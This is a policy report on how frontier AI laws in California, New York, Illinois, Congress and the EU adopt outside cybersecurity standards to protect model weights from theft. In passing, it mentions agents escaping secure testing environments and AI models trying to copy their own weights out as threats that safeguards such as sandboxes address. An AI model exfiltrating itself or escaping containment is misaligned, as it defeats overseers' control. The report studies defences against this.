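# Writing Outside Cybersecurity Standards into Frontier AI Law

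## How a law adopts an outside standard

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers spend heavily on the computing that produces them, but anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model without the developer. A thief avoids both the cost of training and the safeguards that the developer runs on its own servers, such as monitoring users and closing accounts. Nobody can recall a stolen copy. When a model is good enough to help with cyberattacks or weapons, its theft is a public danger as well as a commercial loss. Frontier AI laws, meaning laws and official codes that place duties on developers of the most capable models, now require developers to protect their weights or to publish how they do so.

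A legislature can require "reasonable security" and leave the courts to decide what that means. If it wants more precision, it can write the security rules itself or name a document maintained by a standards body, an organisation that writes technical standards. Naming the document in a law can give it the same legal effect as if the law had printed it in full, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The practice is common in the United States, where federal policy since the 1970s has preferred standards from private bodies to standards written by agencies. *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age* (Bremer, 2013) put the number of standards incorporated in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of federal agencies' rules, at over 9,500. The office that approves these references guessed that the Code would be six or seven times as long if it contained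 all the incorporated material.

### Fixed and moving editions

Standards bodies revise their documents, so a law's drafter has to decide how revisions will affect it. Static incorporation adopts one dated edition, and later editions have no effect until somebody changes the law. Dynamic incorporation adopts the document as its publisher revises it, so the legal duty changes with each new edition.

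With dynamic wording, lawmakers don't have to amend the law each time the outside standard changes. Michael Dorf's *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, which concerns lawmakers who adopt another polity's law in this way, argues that the method reduces the burden of lawmaking and sometimes produces better rules. It also argues that the method delegates lawmaking power, and that the loss to democracy grows as the delegation becomes harder to revoke. That loss would be fairly small for a state legislature that refers to a federal document, since it can remove the reference by an ordinary vote.

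Federal agencies can incorporate only a fixed edition of an outside standard. Part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits each incorporation to the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved, and states: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." That sentence was still in the Code in December 2025. In the eCFR, the Code's online edition, *What is the proper language of incorporation?* requires an agency to use the words "incorporated by reference", give the publication's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, and inform the reader that the publication is a requirement. The agency must also state where people can obtain a copy, a requirement that has led to many copyright lawsuits. When the publication changes, the agency must publish notice of the change and seek approval again, under the Code's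 *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022).

Bremer gives several reasons for the rule. People can find out what the law requires on a given day, and the agency has to judge each new edition, because a sound edition may be followed by an unsound one. Automatic updating would also deprive the public of its chance to comment. It could also violate the constitutional doctrine that limits handing lawmaking power to others, a risk Bremer considers greatest when the publisher is a private body. A reference to future Acts of Congress would raise little difficulty, since Congress already holds that power. Bremer does not say where documents from a federal standards agency fall. They presumably fall in between, because a public body writes them, but usually for a different purpose than that of the law adopting them.

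The rule lets the cited standards go out of date. When Bremer wrote, the workplace safety regulations of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) still referred to crane standards from the 1960s, and the agency had complained that employers struggled even to obtain old editions. Agencies have found ways around this. The Coast Guard can approve equipment that meets a newer edition if the manufacturer proves that it performs at least as well. OSHA can record a purely technical breach as trivial, although the employer still gets a citation. Some agencies issue a "direct final rule", which takes effect without a prior proposal, but a single adverse comment can stop it. These workarounds may be adequate for cranes, but they look slow for securing model weights, because attackers change their methods between editions.

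None of this binds Congress or the states, because part 51 governs only federal agencies' regulations. In 2008 Congress made the toy safety standard of ASTM International, a private standards body, a mandatory federal rule and set its own procedure for updates. ASTM must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission of a proposed revision, which becomes law 180 days after the notice unless the Commission determines within the first 90 days that it does not improve safety. Congress chose a slower procedure for all-terrain vehicles, requiring the Commission to propose a rule and take comments. Bremer recommends statutes of this kind because they require the standards body to report revisions but leave the final decision with the agency.

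States can go further and adopt whichever version of a standard is current. In one chapter of the Texas Health and Safety Code, the section titled *Federal Laws and Regulations; Other Standards* provides that a reference to standards in the publications of private technical or trade organisations "means a reference to the most current version of the publication". However, state constitutions impose limits, and lawyers disagree about how far a phrase such as "as amended" can cover future changes. A drafter who wants dynamic wording has to check the state's law.

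Dynamic wording appears even in federal cybersecurity rulemaking. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is preparing rules that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) define a cloud service provider as an entity offering products or services related to cloud computing. They take the meaning of "cloud computing" from Special Publication 800-145 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, "and any amendatory or superseding document relating thereto". If NIST rewrote its definition, CISA's definition of a cloud provider would change too, without CISA doing anything. CISA's definition contains neither a date nor the words "incorporated by reference", so it does not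 look like a formal incorporation under part 51, and it is uncertain whether a court would hold a company to a later NIST text.

*As Cyber Regulators Rush Toward New Rules, Shifting Foundations May Complicate Compliance*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, objects to the definition's open-ended reference to future documents and to its use of NIST SP 800-145. NIST wrote that document in 2011 for federal agencies and offered it to everyone else for voluntary use. It treats metering, typically by pay-per-use, as an essential feature of cloud services, which may no longer be a useful test. It also describes five characteristics, three service models and four deployment models without explaining how a company should combine them to learn whether a rule covers it. The two objections partly conflict, since automatically adopting new editions is one way to replace a definition from 2011. The objection about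 the document's purpose is harder to answer, because NIST would probably write a new edition for federal agencies too. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the review was still pending on 11 November and the final provisions were unknown.

### How firmly a reference binds

A law that refers to an outside standard can require a company to follow it, reward the company for doing so, or only require the company to explain itself. American lawmakers have tried most of these approaches in the AI laws and bills that Fryc surveyed in *Incentives or Obligations?* for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

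A mandate is the firmest way for a law to adopt an outside standard. Colorado's original AI Act required companies that deploy certain AI systems to run a risk management programme in line with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO 42001, or another recognised framework. The last option loosens the mandate considerably, because someone has to decide which frameworks count as recognised. A New York bill, S 1169, would give that decision to the state's attorney general. Most of the other bills in Fryc's survey leave the question open.

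Some laws do not require companies to follow a standard but give a legal advantage to those that do. A presumption of conformity treats a company that meets the standard as having met the legal duty. Washington's HB 2157 would do this for developers and deployers that follow NIST's framework or ISO 42001, and the EU attaches a similar presumption to standards that the European Commission has requested and cited in its Official Journal. A safe harbour gives a legal defence to a company that follows the standard. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act created one for companies that follow NIST's framework or a recognised equivalent. In court, a presumption usually requires the authority to show why compliance with the standard was not enough, whereas a safe harbour like Texas's requires the company to raise the defence and prove that it complied.

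A duty to consider outside standards is weaker still. Montana requires deployers of AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that takes such standards into account, and a company could presumably comply by studying a standard and rejecting it for good reasons. A duty to disclose is the weakest. California's frontier AI law requires developers to publish whether and how far they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". It doesn't name a specific standard, and a developer that does little to incorporate any would meet that particular duty by truthfully saying so.

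Fryc points out that American courts already admit industry standards as evidence of reasonable care in negligence cases, even when no statute adopts those standards. Compliance does not fully protect a company, since courts have awarded punitive damages against companies that met the industry standard but knew of a remaining danger. A disclosure law may therefore have more force than its text suggests, because a court could later judge a developer by the standards it published.

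How firm a law's requirements should be, given the burden on industry, is disputed. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways of getting AI developers to adopt better security, drawing on expert interviews and seven American compliance regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They rated government-enforced standards highest for security and likely compliance, but also most burdensome for industry. They rated self-regulation with government help lowest for security and likely compliance, and least burdensome. Security conditions for selling AI to the federal government and a certification scheme run by industry fell in between. These judgments rest on analogies with other industries, but they fit the pattern in the state laws, where which document the law names matters more when the reference is firmer.

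### Three documents a law could name

The AI laws and bills above mostly point to general frameworks for managing AI risk, which are not guides to protecting model weights from intruders. A lawmaker concerned with weight security would more naturally look at three other documents.

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls, which are individual security safeguards such as two-person approval for access to a system. NIST wrote it for federal information systems and publishes it free of charge. An organisation starts from a baseline, a preselected set of controls for systems of a given importance, instead of applying the whole catalogue.

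ISO/IEC 27001 comes from two private international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sell copies of it. This management standard sets requirements for how an organisation identifies and treats its information security risks, but leaves much of the choice of safeguards to the organisation. Independent auditors can certify compliance, which is convenient for a regulator with few inspectors.

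RAND, a non-profit research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, in a 2024 report. Each level describes the attackers a developer should be able to withstand, from amateurs at SL1 to the most capable states at SL5. Of the three sets of grades, only RAND's was designed for securing model weights, but it comes from researchers, not a standards body with a procedure for revising it.

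### One sentence, five drafts

Suppose a legislature chooses SP 800-53 and wants to write one sentence about weight security. The table gives five versions of that sentence and the effect each would have when NIST replaces the current Revision 5 with a Revision 6.

| Draft | Sentence in the statute | On the day of Revision 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed edition | "A developer shall protect its model weights with the high-baseline controls of NIST SP 800-53, Revision 5." | Nothing changes. Revision 5 stays the law until the legislature amends the statute. |
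| Current edition | "A developer shall protect its model weights with the high-baseline controls of NIST SP 800-53, as NIST revises it from time to time." | The duty changes at once, without a vote or a regulator's decision. |
| Regulator's choice | "A developer shall protect its model weights with the high-baseline controls of the edition of NIST SP 800-53 that the attorney general designates by rule." | Nothing changes until the attorney general designates Revision 6. |
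| Safe harbour | "A developer that protects its model weights with the high-baseline controls of NIST SP 800-53 has a defence to a claim of inadequate security." | Nobody has a new duty, but it is unclear which revision now earns the defence. |
| Disclosure | "A developer shall publish which security standards, in which editions, it applies to its model weights." | The duty stays the same. A developer that adopts Revision 6 has to update its statement; one that keeps Revision 5 does not. |

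Under the draft that fixes the edition, a developer that moves early to Revision 6 may break the law wherever the new text drops or replaces an old control. OSHA had the same problem with cranes. A clause accepting any later edition that protects at least as well would solve this, provided someone has the authority to judge equivalence.

If a law adopts the current edition of a standard, a new control may require a developer to rebuild part of its computing infrastructure. That takes time, so the provision needs a grace period, like the 180 days in the toy statute. NIST might also relax a control for reasons that make sense in federal offices, and that would weaken the protection of model weights.

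Letting the regulator choose the edition avoids both surprises but depends on a busy office acting. Under Congress's toy safety statute, a new edition takes effect unless the regulator objects, so inaction doesn't block the update. The safe harbour must specify an edition as much as the mandates do. If it follows the current edition, companies can lose their defence the day a new one is published. If it stays with Revision 5, a company can keep its defence for years with outdated protection. Disclosure sets no minimum standard, though it lets outsiders see which companies have fallen behind.

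NIST publishes the control baselines for SP 800-53 in a companion volume, SP 800-53B, which has its own revision history. A law that adopts a fixed version of the baselines would therefore have to specify the edition of both documents.

Any law that names a security standard raises four questions. The first is which edition counts, and whether that can change without action by the lawmaker. The second is who has the power to change the rule, which could be a legislature, a regulator, a public agency such as NIST or a private body. The third is whether the public can read the standard without paying. The fourth is whether a developer that fully followed the standard would stop someone from stealing the model's weights.

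## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the bills in Congress

California, New York and Illinois each have a frontier AI law that covers the security of model weights, but none names a security standard. The laws require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan. An outside standard can become binding under these laws only if the developer puts it in its own plan.

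The three laws apply to nearly the same companies. A "large frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, and none of the laws requires them to have a plan for protecting model weights.

### What the three statutes require

California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. Its central section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. One is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Another is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased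 model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

The statute does not connect standards to weight security. A developer could address standards by describing how it uses NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to judge a model's dangers, and then describe its weight security without mentioning any standard. The word "unreleased" also limits the duty by excluding models whose weights the developer has published. Models that customers can use only through the developer's servers are presumably still covered, since their weights stay private. New York and Illinois use the same word, and neither defines it.

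New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and then rewrote it to match California's law. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists the same subjects as California's law but requires the developer to describe them "in detail". The state could therefore have grounds to object to a framework that covers weight security only in a vague paragraph. How much detail is enough will remain unclear until New York enforces the Act.

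Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315, copies California's wording on standards and weights almost exactly. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The bill became law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the first year, large developers mainly have to register with the state, pay fees and report on new models and incidents. The framework and audit requirements start a year later.

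| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| What it must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each subject | How the developer "approaches" each subject |
| Security standard named | None | None | None |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
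| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A spy who copied a model and used it quietly would not trigger that provision. Under the EU's code of practice, developers report the theft of weights within five days, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR.

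California's legislators deliberately chose disclosure. In SB 53's findings, they declare an intent "to create more transparency" and add that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's legislature adopted nearly the same sentence. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good argument about tests for dangerous capabilities, which researchers are still inventing, but a weaker one about weight security, much of which is ordinary computer security, where NIST and ISO have maintained standards for years.

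### How a developer's framework makes a standard binding

SB 53's penalty clause, which Kodama and Chen quote, covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If a framework states that every system storing model weights meets the high baseline of NIST SP 800-53, Revision 5, and one of those systems lacks a control from that baseline, the developer has broken its framework and therefore violated the statute. The state could fine the developer for departing from SP 800-53 even though the legislature never mentioned that standard. New York and Illinois use the same penalty wording.

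Here the developer, instead of the legislature, chooses the document and decides whether to fix an edition or follow the current one. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the section gives no official the power to reject the change. A company that expected to fail a control could therefore change its commitment before breaking it. Having to justify the change publicly may deter some companies, but the law sets no minimum for what they must commit to.

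How much a developer commits to depends as much on its wording as on the document it cites. If it writes "We apply the high-baseline controls of SP 800-53, Revision 5", an investigator could check each control. "We draw on SP 800-53" commits the developer to very little, and "we use industry-leading security" to almost nothing. The law therefore gives developers a reason to be vague, since the one that makes the most specific promise is the easiest to fine.

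This incentive is limited. For a company at the $500 million threshold, a fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and it is a much smaller share for the leading developers. All three statutes also forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer follows its framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith, so a company that boasts of its security takes some legal risk even when it avoids detail. Still, a lawyer reviewing a draft framework would probably advise against naming a numbered baseline when the statute doesn't require one.

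Two frameworks that developers published before SB 53 took effect show how loose such references can be. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described its recommended protection for models with dangerous capabilities as roughly in line with particular RAND security levels. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed RAND's report, ISO 42001, NIST 800-53 and SOC 2 (an accountants' reporting scheme for a company's security controls) among the guidance with which the company would align "where appropriate". Google's wording at least lets an outsider check whether a given level of protection was in place. Anthropic's wording names more documents but binds the company less, because the company judges what is appropriate. If a framework under SB 53 contained either sentence, a prosecutor would have trouble proving a breach from a single missing control.

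Readers may not see everything a developer has promised, because it can redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Some secrecy is sensible, since a list of the gaps in a company's defences would help a thief. But developers should rarely need to redact the name of a standard, which would be of very little use to one.

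### What an Illinois auditor could check

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside auditor to check whether the developer keeps its commitments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the annual audit as the most significant difference between the Illinois law and the other two. The developer hires the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may read the unredacted framework. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it.

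The Illinois Act requires auditors to work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". These standards govern how an auditor gathers and evaluates evidence, but they do not describe what good security for model weights looks like. An auditor of company accounts also has accounting standards, which set out how the accounts should be prepared, and can therefore report that a balance sheet is wrong. An auditor under the Illinois Act has only the statute's list of subjects and the developer's own framework to judge the developer against.

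In practice the auditor can establish that the framework covers weight security and that the developer followed it. If one company promised the full high baseline of SP 800-53 and missed two of its several hundred controls, the auditor would have to describe those gaps if they were serious enough to count as material deviations. If another company promised "strong protections appropriate to the risk" and had ordinary ones, the auditor could fairly report that it had "substantially complied", although its weights might be much easier to steal.

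Under the Act, the audit report must contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls and explain the audit's methodology, so an auditor could compare the company with SP 800-53 or RAND's levels and disclose having done so. The Act does not require this comparison, and the recommendations it does require concern only better compliance with the Act. It also calls for an auditor with experience of employing or contracting people with expertise in "the safety of frontier models", but does not mention expertise in information security, which an auditor would need to judge how well a company protects its weights.

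While the Illinois bill was in committee, Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry association, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without "established national standards, certifications, or clear regulatory guardrails", according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, had earlier complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. The sponsors responded with amendments on who may perform an audit and what it must include. In Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered the wider criticism by saying that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could already do the work.

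Didech's reply shows that developers will be able to find auditors, but it does not address Linero's complaint about the criteria. Her objection could be met by dropping the audit or by giving auditors a standard, and TechNet's concern about asking private firms to judge without a standard supports the second remedy as much as the first. If Illinois does neither, audit firms may settle on criteria among themselves, since a handful of firms would probably examine most of the large developers and would want to treat them alike. The effective standard would then come from private companies that the developers pay, and the public might see it only in the methodology section of redacted reports.

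### Officials who could name a standard later

New York has no auditor, but its Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue rules and enforce the law, paid for by fees on developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department's rulemaking authority broad and notes that it has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, so it may seek a similar leading role in AI. A rule requiring developers to compare their weight security with a named standard would fit the Act's demand for description "in detail", but a rule requiring them to meet the standard would be easier to challenge in court, because the Act's transparency section sets no minimum level of security.

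The New York office also has an express power to adopt outside documents, but only for reporting incidents. It may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to New York's. If a developer declares its intent to follow the designated document, following it satisfies New York's reporting rule and failing to follow it violates New York's Act. The office must revoke the designation if the document no longer qualifies. This resembles the "regulator's choice" draft in the previous section, but adds a duty to watch for revisions.

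Illinois has a broader version. Its emergency management agency must list qualifying federal documents on its website, and a developer that follows one is "deemed in compliance with this Act" to the extent that it meets the document's standards. To qualify, a document must cover incident reporting, aim to reduce catastrophic risk in substantially the same way as the Act, and require independent audits. It need not cover weight security, so a developer might argue that following a document that omits it satisfies the whole Act. The state could point to the words "to the extent that" in reply, but the drafters could have avoided the argument by making weight security a condition. For now the provision has little practical effect, since Congress has passed no law that requires such audits.

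### State laws and bills that name a document

Legislators have been more willing to name outside standards in laws on ordinary commercial uses of AI. Colorado's original AI Act required deployers to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO 42001 or an equivalent. As Fryc explains, compliance also gave developers, deployers and others a defence if the attorney general sued. The Colorado AI Policy Working Group's latest proposed revision of the Act removes every mention of outside standards.

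Texas adopted the defence without the mandate. The defence costs the state little and gives companies a reason to keep records of how they manage risk. The Texas law does not address theft, and the defence would do little for weight security even if it did, because a company could follow NIST's framework carefully and still store its weights where too many employees could copy them.

Fryc found a similar division among the state bills pending in 2026. Bills on automated decisions named NIST or ISO documents, while bills on frontier models used general phrases such as "industry-consensus best practices". This is probably because NIST's framework and ISO 42001 were available and suited companies that use AI in their business, whereas no equally established document existed for developers of the most capable models. Two of the frontier bills, Illinois's SB 3312 and HB 4799, would at least have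 required anyone amending the law or writing rules under it to also consider outside standards.

An Illinois liability bill pointed to a more specific source. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. It would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could satisfy the publication requirement by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the article on codes of practice, or by making an agreement with a federal agency. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly attaches no date to the European requirements, so a later revision in Europe might change what earns protection in Illinois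 without a vote there.

### The proposals in Congress

Of the federal proposals made in 2026, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has the clearest duty to protect weights. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a published framework, much like California's, that must cover "model-weight cybersecurity" and incorporate widely accepted standards. Unlike the state laws, the bill would also require an Under Secretary of Commerce to set federal minimum requirements for frameworks by rule, with a 180-day deadline and an opportunity for public comment.

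The Under Secretary would therefore decide how specific the federal duty became. The summary calls the rulemaking power "narrow". A minimum requirement could be as general as an instruction to address insider theft, or it could name SP 800-53 or a successor written for AI. If it named a standard, the limits on federal agencies described in the previous section would apply, so the Under Secretary would have to incorporate a fixed edition and repeat the procedure for each new one. Six months is little time to choose a security standard for an industry that has not agreed on one, so the first rule is more likely to be general.

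The bill would also set outside reviewers a harder task than the Illinois audit does. "Very large" developers would have to hire independent verification organisations licensed by the government. The bill text defines their assessment as a review of the "adequacy" of the framework, the company's governance and its handling of risks (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*). In Illinois, a weak framework can pass if the developer follows it. Under the federal bill, a verifier could find the same framework inadequate, but would still need to know what level of risk reduction was "acceptable". The federal minimum requirements would presumably supply part of the answer. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the developers' incident reports (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

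The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action as of 9 September.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, announced a framework on 7 October under which NIST would write risk-based standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. Independent auditors would verify that developers met the federal safeguards before releasing a model. This would answer the objection that TechNet made in Illinois, since the auditors would have standards written by a public body to measure against. The standards would in effect be mandatory, whereas NIST's standards are usually voluntary for private companies. MeriTalk's list of the risks they would address includes cyberattacks, loss of human control and agents that escape secure testing environments. It does not include theft of weights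 by people, although controls that kept an agent from leaving a test environment would overlap with those that stop an intruder from taking files out. Cantwell has not put the framework into a bill.

The AI Cyber Defense Act also relies on NIST, but its standards would be voluntary. Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced it on 22 October, and the House referred it to its science committee. The bill would have NIST work with industry on standards against distillation attacks, in which outsiders extract a model's abilities without copying its weights, typically by collecting large numbers of its answers. The standards would not address the main problem, since a company could follow them exactly and still have its weights stolen. MeriTalk reports that NIST would have to publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but that the bill sets no deadline for establishing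 them.

A voluntary NIST standard might still gain some legal force through the state laws. It would be a national standard, and California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards. A developer that promised in its framework to follow the standard could then be fined for not following it, without Congress imposing a duty or the states having to choose a standard.

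The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine whether a model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, unless the government missed its deadline. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. As MeriTalk describes it, the review covers what a model can do, and the bill does not separately require developers to protect model weights. The NSA might recommend better security for a dangerous model, but that recommendation would apply only to that model, not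 to the whole industry. The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill and had been showing it to lawmakers, Politico reported on 16 October. According to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk of catastrophe to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. These duties would bind developers, but the reported terms don't require them to secure model weights or give any body the job of writing a security standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker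 than the FRONTIER Act. The reports named no member of Congress who had agreed to introduce it.

The draft would also override certain state laws, including some in force in California. If that covered the framework duty in SB 53, a developer's promises about weight security would no longer be enforceable under California law, and the federal bill as reported would not replace them. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill that raises the same concern. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases and displace state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September. A general duty of care might cover poorly guarded weights, but a court would have to decide what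 protection was adequate, possibly after a theft.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, after New York's law has taken effect.

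## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Unlike the three American state laws, the European Union's AI Act sets a minimum level of security for the most capable models. Article 55(1)(d) requires the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. A company can therefore follow its own security plan in full and still break the law if the European Commission finds the plan too weak. The Act does not name a security standard to define "adequate".

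A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks. It has systemic risk when its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. There is no revenue threshold. The Act's recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide courts in reading it but do not bind anyone on their own. *Recital 115*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, extends cybersecurity protection "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle", so a provider may have to guard a model while it is still training it. The recital also lists model theft among the threats and suggests securing the weights.

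### Three ways to show compliance

Article 55 lets a provider follow a harmonised standard or an approved code of practice, or use other means and persuade the Commission that they are adequate.

A harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the Commission to Europe's standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations of national standards organisations. If they accept, a technical committee drafts the text, the national members comment and vote, and the bodies publish it. The Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act, according to its *General FAQ*, and if so cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Only that citation creates the presumption of conformity. The think tank CSIS, in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, classes the AI Act as product safety legislation, a type of EU law that relies heavily on such standards.

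Under Article 40, the presumption extends only as far as the standard covers the legal duty. Suppose a cited standard required two people to approve every transfer of model weights. A provider that enforced the rule would not have to prove that two approvals were enough, but the Commission could still demand documents to check that the provider enforced it. If the standard left out theft by employees, the provider would have to justify its defences against such theft without the presumption. The Commission could also try to show that a provider had met the standard and was still badly protected, though it would then be arguing against a standard it had approved.

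The Commission cites dated editions of harmonised standards in the Official Journal. A revised edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it too, so this is static incorporation, with a public authority deciding on each update. The public may also be able to read the standards for free, following a 2024 ruling on access to them by the EU's Court of Justice.

The code of practice has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. Under Article 56, the Commission's AI Office encourages the drafting of codes, and Article 55 lets providers rely on them until a harmonised standard is published. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the present code, which was published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the member states confirmed it as an "adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI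 obligations under AI Act*. However, the code's own objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory can therefore use a method the regulator has already accepted as suitable, but is not presumed to comply.

A provider that does not sign the code can use "other appropriate methods" to show compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It could show the Commission an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or an assessment against RAND's levels, but nobody has promised that either would be enough. Since no harmonised standard covers Article 55, a provider must choose between the code and its own method. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي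 يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

### The code's security commitment

Commitment 6 of the code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers model weights. Signatories commit to adequate protection, so that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release remain acceptable. The commitment lasts until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It doesn't apply to a model less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. The Act contains no such exemption, and the code has no method for comparing models with different strengths.

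Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences should withstand. The goal must include outside attackers not working for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects, given its models' current and future capabilities. The glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. Insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies, and AI models that try to copy their own weights out. The code does not list state intelligence services, so the goal covers them only if the signatory "expects" them, though a developer of a leading model would find it hard to claim that it expected none.

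Measure 6.2 then requires safeguards that meet the goal, including those listed in Appendix 4. The appendix pairs each objective with a method. To account for all copies of the weights, for example, a signatory keeps a secure register of every device and location that stores them. To prevent access in storage and transit, it encrypts the weights with at least 256-bit security and keeps the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that protects cryptographic keys. Other methods include:

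- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage
- limits on output rates, so that an attacker cannot drain the weights through an interface
- checks at least every six months on who and what has access
- background checks on staff who might obtain access
- sandboxes, isolated environments that stop a model from reaching its own weights.

A signatory can replace any listed method with another that achieves the same objective. It must justify the replacement in the Model Report, a document on the model's risks and safeguards that goes to the AI Office. This avoids a problem with the draft statutes discussed earlier, under which a company with newer and better protection might break the law because the statute cites a fixed edition of a standard. However, the AI Office has to judge equivalence case by case.

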